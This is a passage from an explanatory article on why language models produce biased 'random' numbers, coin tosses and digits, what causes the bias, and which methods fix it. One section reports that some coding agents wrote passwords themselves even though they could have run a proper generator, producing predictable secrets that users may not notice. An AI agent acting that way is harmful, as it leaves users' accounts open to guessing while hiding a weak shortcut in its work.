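Sequences allow a closer comparison with people, because psychologists have measured the same errors for decades. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models to flip 20 coins and compared the results with published data from human experiments, including the online workers' strings of eight tosses. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

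The models started with heads even more often than people do. At a temperature of 1, between 81 and 100 percent of each model's sequences began with heads, compared with 57 to about 80 percent in the human data. When the prompt asked for only one toss, Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 calls at temperatures up to 1.

People tend to begin with whichever side of a coin the instructions mention first, but most of the models did not. Qwen 2.5 began 47 percent of its sequences with heads when the prompt mentioned heads first, and 91 percent with heads when it mentioned tails first. Llama 3 also began with heads more often when tails was mentioned first, while GPT-3.5 shifted toward the side mentioned first, as people do. These figures are rough because many replies were unusable at the temperature used, 1.5.

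All six models switched between heads and tails too often. Even at higher temperatures, most switched about five times in eight tosses, or 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin and 53 to 61 percent for people. If its tosses followed no other pattern, a source that switched that often would produce a run of six in only about 23 percent of 200-toss lists. Varga's classroom rule would therefore catch such a model more reliably than it would catch a pupil.

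By the NIST formula, a tester could usually detect the bias from about 40 neighboring pairs, or two to three of these 20-toss sequences. That is about a fifth of the data needed to detect the bias of a person who switches 60 percent of the time.

The models' tosses also contained too few long runs and too many nearly even splits of heads and tails. People make both errors, but most models showed them more strongly. GPT-3.5 was an exception. It sometimes produced runs of five or more, and at low temperatures it favored tails after starting with heads.

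Van Koevering and Kleinberg also tested how well a simple statistical model could predict the eighth toss from the previous seven. On Kleinberg and colleagues' scale, where pure guessing gives an error of 0.25, the error was 0.149 for Llama 3 and about 0.244 for people. Someone betting on the next toss could win up to about 82 percent of the time with Llama 3's tosses and 58 percent with people's.

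Llama 3.1, a later version of the same model, was less predictable than people, with an error of 0.248. One difference is that about 97 percent of Llama 3's sequences began with HTHH, compared with 6 percent of fair coin sequences, while Llama 3.1 did not show this pattern. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

Over-alternation depended on the layout of the answer. Llama 3 switched letters 65 percent of the time when it put spaces between them, but only 38 percent when it wrote them without spaces. Without spaces, it repeated letters too often, which is the opposite of the usual human error.

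How often Llama 3.1 switched also depended on the wording of the task. It switched most often, 80 percent of the time, when asked to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or a control group. Staff in a clinical trial that used such a list could guess the next patient's group four times out of five, which would defeat the purpose of random assignment.

### Invented digits

Repetition avoidance was even more extreme in digits. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of the digits 0 to 9 from GPT-3.5 and compared them with results from an earlier experiment with 37 people:

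| Pairs of neighboring digits | GPT-3.5 | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice, such as 4-4 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 10% |
| One step up, such as 4-5 | 6.3% | 15.4% | 9% |
| One step down, such as 5-4 | 7.8% | 16.9% | 9% |

GPT-3.5 was much further from random than people were on repeats, although Harrison describes the model as better at avoiding repetitive patterns. The model came closer to chance than people did on counting up and down, which it did too rarely and they did too often.

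A single list can be enough to reveal such a strong bias against repeats. At GPT-3.5's rate, about 90 percent of 100-digit lists would contain no immediate repeats, compared with one in 34,000 fair lists. A list without repeats is about 30,000 times more likely to come from this model than from a fair source, if both produce equally many lists. Counting how often each digit appears would reveal almost nothing, because each digit made up between 9.9 and 10.3 percent of the digits across all the sequences.

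Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for one digit at a time and listed all the earlier digits in each prompt. The digits were fairly uniform, but the model tended to avoid the values it had given in the last ten or so places. People also avoid their recent digits. When the prompt included only the last digit, the model went back and forth between 7 and low digits, mainly 1 and 2.

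In batch generation, Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 digits in one reply. Some batches were reasonably uniform but repeated the same values every ten places, the same fault as in 0123456789 written over and over. People also cycle through digits, but more loosely, repeating some before they have used them all.

Separate batches can also resemble one another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 values for each of several target distributions. The lists had nearly the right proportions, as the prompt required, but the values came in almost the same order every time. Each list might pass a test of its counts, but anyone comparing two of them could see at once that they were not independent. Gu and colleagues likewise found that the first numbers in Gemini's batches were far from uniform across repeated runs,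 even when the batches as a whole were fairly uniform.

### Passwords that repeat

These biases can do harm when someone uses a model to generate a secret such as a password. In February 2026 the security firm Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, a test of passwords written by language models. Researchers sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to each of several models 50 times, in separate conversations.

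Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. An attacker who knew that Claude had written a password in this way could try that string first and be right about 36 percent of the time. Yet the string looks strong, with 16 characters that mix capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols, and standard password checkers rated it as excellent.

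Claude also avoided repetition in its passwords, and none of the 50 contained the same character twice. If a program draws 16 characters at random from the 94 on a standard keyboard, about a quarter of the passwords have no repeated character, so getting 50 in a row by chance would be practically impossible.

Other models favored different characters. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with v, and almost half of those continued with Q. Almost half of Gemini 3 Flash's began with K or k.

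Security experts measure password strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. Slashdot's *LLM-Generated Passwords Look Strong but Crack in Hours, Researchers Find* (2026) reports Irregular's estimate that 16-character passwords from language models have 20 to 27 bits, compared with 98 to 120 for random ones. A 27-bit password has about 134 million possibilities, few enough for an old computer to try in hours, while a 98-bit password has about $3 \times 10^{29}$.

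The security expert Bruce Schneier, who was not surprised by the results, warns in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the problem will matter more as autonomous AI agents begin to create accounts. Irregular found that some coding agents wrote passwords themselves even though they could have run a proper generator, and a user who doesn't read the code may never notice.

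### Human and model errors compared

Models make many of the same errors as people, usually in a stronger form. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because human studies pool the answers of many people with different habits, while 200 calls to one model are more like 200 answers from a single person who forgets each one. Pooling answers from different models narrows the gap only a little. In an equal mix of answers from the six models that picked numbers from 1 to 100, at least 28 percent of the answers would still be the number 42.

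Language models can give the same long answer again and again, which is the closest thing to an error with no human counterpart. Two strangers may both say 7, but they are very unlikely to invent the same 16-character password. Someone looking for fabricated data could therefore check whether supposedly unrelated data sets share the same values or the same order, a test that would rarely catch human fabricators.

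| Error | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring 7 from 1 to 10 | 7 is the most common choice | 97% of picks by GPT-4o | Same number, very concentrated in the model |
| Favoring one number from 1 to 100 | Several popular numbers, no agreed favorite | 11% of picks by GPT-5.4, 100% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually much stronger |
| Starting with heads | 57% to about 80% | 81% to 100% across six older models | Usually stronger |
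| Starting with the side mentioned first | Strong tendency | GPT-3.5 did; Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 did the reverse | Mostly doesn't match |
| Over-alternation | 53% to 61% switches | About 71% in most of the six older models | Stronger, but reversed in some layouts |
| Too few long runs | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, except for GPT-3.5 | Usually stronger |
| Repeating digits too rarely | 7.6% of pairs | 0.1% for GPT-3.5 | Much stronger |
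| Counting up or down | Too often in some experiments | Too rarely for GPT-3.5 | Opposite |
| Cycling through the digits | Loose cycles | Exact cycles of ten in some Gemini batches | More rigid |
| Too little spread in invented measurements | Yes, in fabricated Stroop data | Yes, in heights from six models | Similar |
| Repeating a long answer exactly in separate requests | No close counterpart | 18 of 50 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 | Distinctive of models |

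## Where do a model's favored numbers come from?

Nothing in a request for a number from 1 to 100 points to 42 or 47, so the preference must come from the model or the software around it. These numbers may be common in the training text, instruction tuning may have taught the model to settle on one answer, or the way the software turns probabilities into text may favor them. These causes can also act together. Researchers have tested some of them by changing one thing and measuring the effect, but for others they have only a correlation.

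### Numbers in the training text

A base model learns to predict text, so it should pick up any imbalance in the numbers people write. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted digits in a 22-terabyte collection of text for training open models. Low digits were much more common than high ones, roughly as Benford's law predicts.

They then gave six models math problems whose correct answers together contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many low digits, especially 1s. When Mistral-7B got an answer wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be low.

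Shao and colleagues also scored how strongly the models' neurons, which are small computing units, favor each digit. Each digit's total score correlated at 0.949 with its frequency in the training text. But with only ten digits, other quantities that decline from 1 to 9 could correlate about as well.

When Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favored 1, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers to root problems fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percent. In most other cases the drop was smaller. The neurons therefore help to cause the surplus of 1s, but the experiment doesn't show that the training text made them favor 1. The researchers say that showing that would require changing the training itself.

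Digit frequency can't explain the best-known favorites, because it would lead models choosing from 1 to 10 to favor 1, and most favor 7. A likelier source is text in which people pick numbers. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Kubovy and Psotka pooled four surveys in which 28 percent of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. Gu and colleagues suggest that models favor 7 and 42 because both are common in the training data, but they didn't count how often either number appears there.

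Researchers can directly test the effect of training text by choosing the text themselves. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the numbers from zero to two million, written out in words. When every number was equally likely to appear in the training data, the model's probabilities came close to uniform overall.

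But the model gave too much probability to the numbers from "one" to "ten" and to multiples of ten. These were no more common than other numbers on their own, but they often appeared inside other numbers, as "one" does in "one hundred and nine". A model can therefore favor a number even if people don't write it as an answer unusually often.

Ranga and colleagues controlled the training data, so this is good evidence of a cause. But the models had about 6 million adjustable values, while even a small chatbot has billions. It is unknown whether the same effect contributes to a chatbot's preference for 42.

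### Are invented coin tosses memorized?

A model might also repeat whole random-looking sequences from its training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched about 2.1 million documents and found fewer than 20 sequences of ten or more coin tosses. They also counted strings of the letters H and T in much larger collections, and most of these strings came from computer code. After an H, the next letter was another H 62 to 81 percent of the time. A model that copied this pattern would switch between H and T too rarely, but the models switch too often.

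In another test, five models each received the first 4 or 10 tosses of a sequence that model had written earlier and were asked for the rest. If the models had memorized these sequences, the new tosses should have matched the originals. Individual tosses matched about half the time, as expected by chance, and no continuation matched completely.

It is still unknown why Llama 3 tends to open with HTHH. The opening looks like a memorized fragment, but it isn't unusually common in the text researchers searched. The tokens alone don't explain it either, because Llama 3.1 divides text into tokens in the same way and doesn't have this tendency.

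The models switched between outcomes most often when assigning patients to treatment or control, but two-outcome sequences in the medical writing that Van Koevering and Kleinberg examined switched only 33 percent of the time. The models therefore probably did not learn to over-alternate by copying such sequences. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that the models may instead have picked up phrases about balance, such as "every other patient". A model could also have learned from descriptions of chance that random sequences should look well mixed.

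### What instruction tuning changes

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared base models with their tuned versions by calculating the probability of each answer directly instead of counting replies. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distribution from Google's Gemma 3 4B had a total variation distance from uniform of 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after. When the researcher started the reply with "Answer:", the tuned model gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 100 percent.

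Tuning also changed which kinds of numbers the models avoided. Base models gave multiples of 10, excluding the ends of the range, about their fair share of the probability, while tuned models gave them at most 12 percent of that share. Base models already produced the ends of the range only 30 to 60 percent as often as a typical number in between, and tuned models almost never produced them.

These habits only partly match Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of people's choices. They suggested that people want a number that seems spontaneous and so rule out the ends of the range, even numbers and other obvious choices. Tuned models avoid the ends, and from 1 to 100 they prefer odd numbers. But the explanation doesn't include avoiding round numbers. Tuning also didn't give every model the same favorite, since the probability of 17 rose in 10 of the 15 pairs and fell in 5.

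In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared four tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with the base model. When asked for a number from 0 to 10, all four tuned versions gave 7 far too often. Their answers were roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base model's, by a measure related to chi-square. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

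The tuned models also avoided repetition. Their lists of ten numbers most often contained no repeated values, while the base model's most often contained three, as fair random lists do.

The difference also appears in the next-token probabilities that Gu and colleagues measured for the digits 0 to 9. In the base versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3 7B, every digit had a probability between 5 and 14 percent. In the tuned Qwen3-8B, two digits had a combined probability of 97 percent, and in the tuned OLMo-3, one digit had a probability of 69 percent.

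By these probabilities, the base models are 0.12 and 0.11 from uniform, and the tuned models are 0.77 and 0.65 from uniform. The base models are about as biased as the imaginary source that favors 7 and 8. A chi-square test would need about 190 digits to reliably detect the bias in the base Qwen3-8B.

### Adding the tuning a little at a time

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* followed the change through successive stages of training. The researchers gave each model five tasks, such as tossing a fair coin or choosing evenly from 1 to 5, and made 200 requests for each. They then averaged the total variation distances between the answers and the requested distributions:

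| Model and training | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After also learning which of two answers is preferred | 0.411 |
| After also earning rewards for answers that can be checked | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base model | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 after further training on code | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 after instruction tuning | 0.540 |

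OLMo-2 got worse at every training stage. Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't show what effect any stage would have alone. Qwen2.5 became slightly more accurate after further training on code, which suggests that the problem comes from the kind of training, not the amount.

There was one unfair difference in this comparison. The base models saw three worked examples before each request, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models saw none. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which every model received the same prompt and only its weights changed. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the tuning update. The researchers added a fraction $\alpha$ of that update to the base model:

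$$\text{new weights} = \text{base weights} + \alpha \times (\text{tuned weights} - \text{base weights})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model. A value of 1.25 makes the change from tuning 25% larger.

| Fraction of update, $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (first tuning stage only) | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
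| Qwen2.5 (all instruction tuning) | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grows as the researchers add more of the update, apart from a negligible dip at the start for OLMo-2. This is the strongest evidence that tuning causes the concentration, because nothing else changed. It doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible, and both models are small, with about 7 billion weights.

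Base models also miss their targets. The study tested three of them on two uneven distributions over five options, and they missed by 0.30 to 0.37. Tuning helped in one case, where the models were asked for one outcome 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. The tuned Llama 3.1 came within 0.02 of the target, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

### Why training can favor a single answer

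The two kinds of training reward different things. A base model is penalized by $-\log p$ for each piece of text, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that piece. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, so if 28 percent of the people who pick a digit there write 7, the model does best by giving 7 a probability of 28 percent.

Training on rewards usually scores one answer at a time. If digit $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ and the model gives it with probability $p_i$, the model's average reward is

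$$\sum_i p_i r_i$$

Suppose graders give 7 an average score of 0.51 and every other digit 0.50. A model that chooses evenly among the ten digits averages 0.501, while one that always answers 7 averages 0.51. Training for the highest score therefore favors always answering 7, even though the graders barely prefer it. A grader who sees only one reply can't tell that every other user received the same number.

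*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* offers this explanation and proposes scoring groups of answers together as a remedy, but the researchers didn't test it. Rewards can't be the whole cause, because the mean distance for Mistral-7B rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning that its developers describe as imitation of example answers, without training on human preferences. Perhaps most example requests have one correct answer, so imitating the answers teaches a model to be confident even when its answers should vary.

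### Why a higher temperature doesn't repair the bias

A user might hope to restore the variety by raising the temperature. The effect depends on the gap $g$ between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest answers, A and B, at a temperature of 1. At temperature $T$, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{g/T}$$

When GPT-4o had to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the gap was 14.75. Without instructions about percentages, the gap was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model more certain of one answer.

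Even a gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7/3, so

$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(7/3)} = \frac{14}{0.847} \approx 16.5$$

The measured gap of 14.75 requires a temperature of 17.4. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, and at that temperature a gap of 14 still produces A 99.9 percent of the time. The right temperature also depends on the request. Another of the study's targets, with probabilities of 40 and 30 percent for the two most likely options, would need a temperature of about 56.

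A temperature of 16.5 would also make nonsense likely, because it raises the probability of every other token. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens each had a log-probability 30 below that of A, they would almost never appear at a temperature of 1. At 16.5, each would be about 16 percent as likely as A, and the combined chance of getting A or B would fall to roughly one in 11,000.

When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, the numbers still failed the statistical tests, and the models often failed to put an answer in the requested format.

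Other sampling settings explain little of the bias. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a common version of this rule typically added only 0.035 to the distance from uniform for numbers from 1 to 30.

*The Randomness Floor* measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are across all the tokens it can produce, not just numbers, on a scale from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 for certainty about one token. Three large models scored about 0.34 on average when continuing ordinary text and 0.30 after meaningless prompts, such as random characters. Most of the concentration therefore remains without a meaningful prompt.

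This finding provides little evidence about favored numbers, because a model that writes readable text shouldn't choose evenly among all its tokens. A base model can be far from uniform over its whole vocabulary and still close to uniform over ten digits. The three large models were also instruction-tuned, so the scores don't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the original training text.

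### Tokens and layout

Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 all switched between heads and tails less often when Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for coin tosses without spaces. The alternation rate fell from 0.649 to 0.382 for Llama 3, from 0.647 to 0.384 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.682 to 0.597 for GPT-4. The researchers varied only the requested format, so the format must have caused these changes.

Tokenization is one possible reason. When spaces separate the tosses, each H or T is a separate token, so the model makes a new choice for every toss. Without spaces, a single token can contain two tosses, such as HT or HH.

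Van Koevering and Kleinberg tried to test this by preventing Llama 3.1 from using tokens that contain several tosses. Its alternation rate barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.640, and they concluded that such tokens didn't cause the model's habits. But Llama 3.1 had produced none of these tokens in that test even before the ban, so the result can't show whether they did.

### Changing a favorite inside the model

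Tokens also affect how a model chooses a number. Qwen3 models write 17 as a 1 followed by a 7, so a preference for 17 involves two choices. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) increased the activity of one neuron in Qwen3-4B just before it answered a request for a number from 1 to 30, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. The edit ended before the model processed the 1, but its effect persisted in the model's stored calculations and changed the second digit.

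When the range was 1 to 40, switching off the same neuron raised the share of answers that were 17 from 2 to 77 percent across 16 new wordings of the request. Similar edits to one neuron in each of two related models raised that share from 0 to 69 percent and from 15 to 95 percent. Switching off any of 100 randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Huang and Liu searched for neurons with a strong influence, so the size of the effect isn't typical of other neurons. Their edits show that a single neuron can change the model's choice of number, but not how training gave it that influence. To find out why a large model favors 42, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on text that contains 42 more or less often, and none of these studies did that.

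## What does it take for a model to produce numbers that pass as random?

A user who needs random numbers can supply randomness from outside or let the model run code. Both help more than rewording the request, and neither requires retraining the model or editing its neurons, which users can't do.

### Rewording the request

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared ten prompts for GPT-4o on the same five tasks, which included choosing evenly from 1 to 5, tossing a fair coin, and giving A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Eight prompts asked for one answer at a time, 200 times per task, and two asked the model to describe the distribution instead.

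| Prompt | Mean total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Naming the bias and telling the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Describing the task in the third person | 0.50 |
| Giving 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Apologizing for unclear instructions and restating the target | 0.48 |
| Giving a full procedure for drawing at random | 0.48 |
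| Reporting the model's own past results to it | 0.47 |
| Asking for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Asking for a list of 20 values that fits the target | 0.03 |
| Asking for the probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

Even a perfect source would average about 0.04 on these tasks, because 200 draws rarely match the target exactly. The scores for the first eight prompts are all far from that. Feedback on their scores greatly helped Neuringer's students, but it barely helped GPT-4o, which can't carry practice over from one conversation to the next.

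A few prompts helped on one task but not on others. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance for a fair coin from 0.475 to 0.11 but did not help with the 70/30 split. Naming the bias in the prompt brought the 70/30 split closer to its target but worsened results on another task.

The full procedure failed because it needed a random number to start with. It told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. In 200 attempts, the model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it followed the procedure correctly and answered A every time. On the task of choosing evenly from 1 to 5, only 37.5 percent of GPT-4o's answers matched the one the procedure required for the number it had generated.

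Wording can matter more for other models. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 for a 0 or a 1 at 101 different target probabilities. The average distance from the target was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 when it gave both probabilities. The best wording differed between models, and asking for longer reasoning had no consistent effect.

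### Why a correct description is not a draw

GPT-4o can describe the distributions accurately, coming within 0.05 of the target on every task. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did equally well when asked for lists.

Language models are bad at drawing random samples, even when they can describe the distribution correctly. The correct description of a fair coin is always "half heads, half tails", but it doesn't determine how the next toss will land. To simulate a toss, the model still has to pick a side, and its picks have to vary across tosses.

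The lists of 20 are also descriptions, although they look more like draws. In ten lists of numbers from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave each number exactly 40 times out of 200. Fair draws would produce such an even split only about once in 28,500 tries. The lists also had nearly the same order each time, so taking the first value from each would again give a single favored number.

The model fits the target by arranging values within a reply, which it can't do when the reply holds only one. When it was asked for a "list" of one number from 1 to 5, the distance was 0.60. The distance fell to 0.24 for lists of two and to zero for lists of five, which have room for each number once.

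A model's description of a distribution becomes useful when something else draws the numbers. When a prompt asked GPT-4o for probabilities, the researchers used ordinary software to draw 200 values from the probabilities it gave.

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the same idea to open-ended requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, and drawing one according to those probabilities. The method helps when the user can't list the possible answers in advance.

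Describing the distribution of answers also worked better than giving repeated answers on real opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered 100 survey questions in the roles of 100 different people, the distance between its pooled answers and those of real respondents was 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when the model described how the public would answer, and was 0.23 with verbalized sampling. These distances are larger than those on the five tasks because the model also had to estimate the distribution.

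The probabilities may add little if the only aim is variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 68 percent of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 50 answers, and 69 percent with verbalized sampling's original prompt. It covered 90 percent when simply asked for all the answers in the user's message instead of in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

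### Accepting or rejecting a coin toss

Xiao and colleagues developed a method called verbalized rejection sampling, in which an outside program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and the model only decides whether to keep it. The program keeps making proposals until the model accepts one.

The method adapts a standard statistical technique. If the target probability of value $x$ is $P(x)$ and the program proposes it with probability $Q(x)$, the model should accept it with probability

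$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. For a target of 70 percent 1s, $M$ is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore always accept a 1 and accept a 0 with a probability of 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or 3/7. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would keep all 500 or so 1s and about 214 of the 0s, and 500 out of 714 is 70 percent.

Llama 3.1's average distance from the target, across four wordings and all 101 target probabilities, fell from 0.20 to 0.06. With 100 values per target, even a perfect source would average about 0.03. The method also reduced bias in three other models.

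Although accepting a 0 three times in seven is itself a random choice, this works partly because the model has fewer random choices to make. It can accept every 1, and its mistakes with the 0s only partly carry over to the share of 1s. If it accepts half of the 0s instead of three in seven, an error of about 7 percentage points, the share of 1s falls from 70 to 66.7 percent, an error of 3.3 points.

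The outside program also supplies much of the randomness. For a fair coin, it supplies all of it, because the model should accept every proposal. When Xiao and colleagues removed this randomness by always proposing a 1 and measuring how often Llama 3.1 accepted it, the distance was 0.12. That is smaller than when the model is asked for a number directly, but twice the distance of the full method. The wording therefore explains some of the improvement, though not because it leads to better arithmetic. Llama 3.1 often left $M$ out of its calculation, and telling it to include $M$ made the full method slightly worse.

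### Making a random string first

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a method that needs no outside program. The model writes a string of random-looking characters, does arithmetic on the whole string and uses the result to choose its answer.

Suppose the string is k7Qz and the options are rock, paper and scissors. Computers store these four characters as the numbers 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by three leaves a remainder of 2. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 stand for rock, paper and scissors, the answer is scissors. Models often chose this method themselves when the options were equally likely. When the target probabilities were unequal, they often used a more complicated formula in which the order of the characters also matters.

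Adding up the characters works because their biases largely cancel out. If each character's number is odd 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the sum of four is odd 49.92 percent of the time. The characters in a model's string aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable formula still gives nearly uniform results if the string is long enough and no character is too predictable from those before it.

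They tested five models on five tasks, with ten sets of 100 requests for each. The scores below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, another measure of the gap between two distributions, multiplied by 1,000. Lower scores are better, and even a standard generator doesn't score zero with 100 draws.

| Task | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, string | DeepSeek-R1, plain | DeepSeek-R1, string | Standard generator |
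|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin with 30% heads | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, equally likely | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Rock 10%, paper 20%, scissors 70% | 113.1 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one at 36% and the rest at 8% | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

With the string, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the generator on every task. GPT-4o also improved greatly but remained clearly worse than the generator. Samples of this size can't rule out smaller biases.

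The method also worked against opponents built to exploit patterns. DeepSeek-R1 played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten such programs, which could see every earlier move. It roughly broke even when it used the string and did worse when it was only told to mix up its moves.

The method can fail if the model uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character, so any bias in that character biased its answers. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may also get the arithmetic wrong.

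Arithmetic on a string can't produce random-looking digits if the model often repeats the same string, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with passwords in Irregular's test. If a model wrote the same string in 36 percent of its replies, the digit computed from it would appear in at least 36 percent of them, when each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in about 10 percent.

A user can also create variety by changing the prompt at random. If a model tends to choose the third option whatever it is, shuffling the options before each request makes every option equally likely to be third. But shuffling can't make one option come up exactly 70 percent of the time. Misaki and Akiba found that shuffling combined with 50 different wordings worked well for equally likely options but worse for uneven ones.

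### Supplying a random number

The procedure that failed for GPT-4o works if the random number comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked models to use it to draw from a given distribution.

In one example, the number was 0.639 and the options were red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. Seven equal intervals between 0 and 1 are each 0.143 wide. The fifth runs from 0.571 to 0.714, so the answer is the fifth color, purple. Multiplying gives the same result more quickly. Seven times 0.639 is 4.47, so the number lies past four whole intervals, in the fifth.

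A bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution, requires the inverse of its cumulative distribution. The cumulative distribution $\Phi(z)$ gives the share of values that lie below $z$ standard deviations from the mean. The inverse works backward, from a share to a value. For a supplied number $u$, the draw from a curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$x = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$$

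If $u$ is 0.025, the draw should be the value that 2.5 percent of the distribution lies below, which is 1.96 standard deviations under the mean. For heights with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, that is 169 − 19.6 = 149.4 cm. Low, middle and high values of $u$ are equally likely, so the heights have the right spread, unlike those that models generate directly.

Gu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Each p-value in the table is the probability that a fair source would fit the target at least as badly. Values above 0.05 count as a pass.

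| Size of Qwen3 model (weights) | Digits 0 to 9 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | practically 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | practically 0 |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | practically 0 |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The 0.23 probably repeats because the four larger models correctly converted the same supplied numbers into the same digits. The bell curve requires a larger model because the inverse has no simple formula and the model has to approximate it. When Qwen3-32B drew from a bell curve without a supplied number, its p-value was about $10^{-104}$. It could evidently do the arithmetic but lacked a random number to apply it to.

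### Running a generator by reasoning alone

A pseudo-random generator can produce many numbers from one seed, the starting value. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a simple generator and a seed, and had them work out the result without running anything. The generator updates its current number $s$ by the rule

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1103515245\,s + 12345) \bmod 2^{31}$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The last digit of the new number is the random digit. Starting from the seed 1000, the multiplication and addition give 1,103,515,257,345. Dividing by $2^{31}$, which is 2,147,483,648, leaves a remainder of 1,856,145,921, so the digit is 1.

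Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit 21 percent of the time, Qwen3-4B 93 percent, Qwen3-8B 97.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94 percent. But Gemini was right less than 5 percent of the time when it had to draw from a bell curve this way, which takes two steps of the generator. The seed is small, but the number after the first step usually has nine or ten digits, and Gemini made mistakes when it multiplied that by another ten-digit number.

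When models chose their own seeds, they favored certain ones, so the original bias returned. The researchers instead supplied a different seed with each request. They suggest producing these seeds by, for example, counting up from a constant.

Seeding this generator with consecutive numbers creates a new pattern. The seeds 1000 to 1009 give the digits 1, 8, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9 and 6, each digit exactly once. An even seed always gives an odd digit and an odd seed an even one, so consecutive seeds never give the same digit. The digits from Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a chi-square p-value of 1.00, which means the counts were more even than chance would normally produce. A tester who counted repeats would quickly reject such a sequence. Modern standard generators don't have this flaw.

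### Running code

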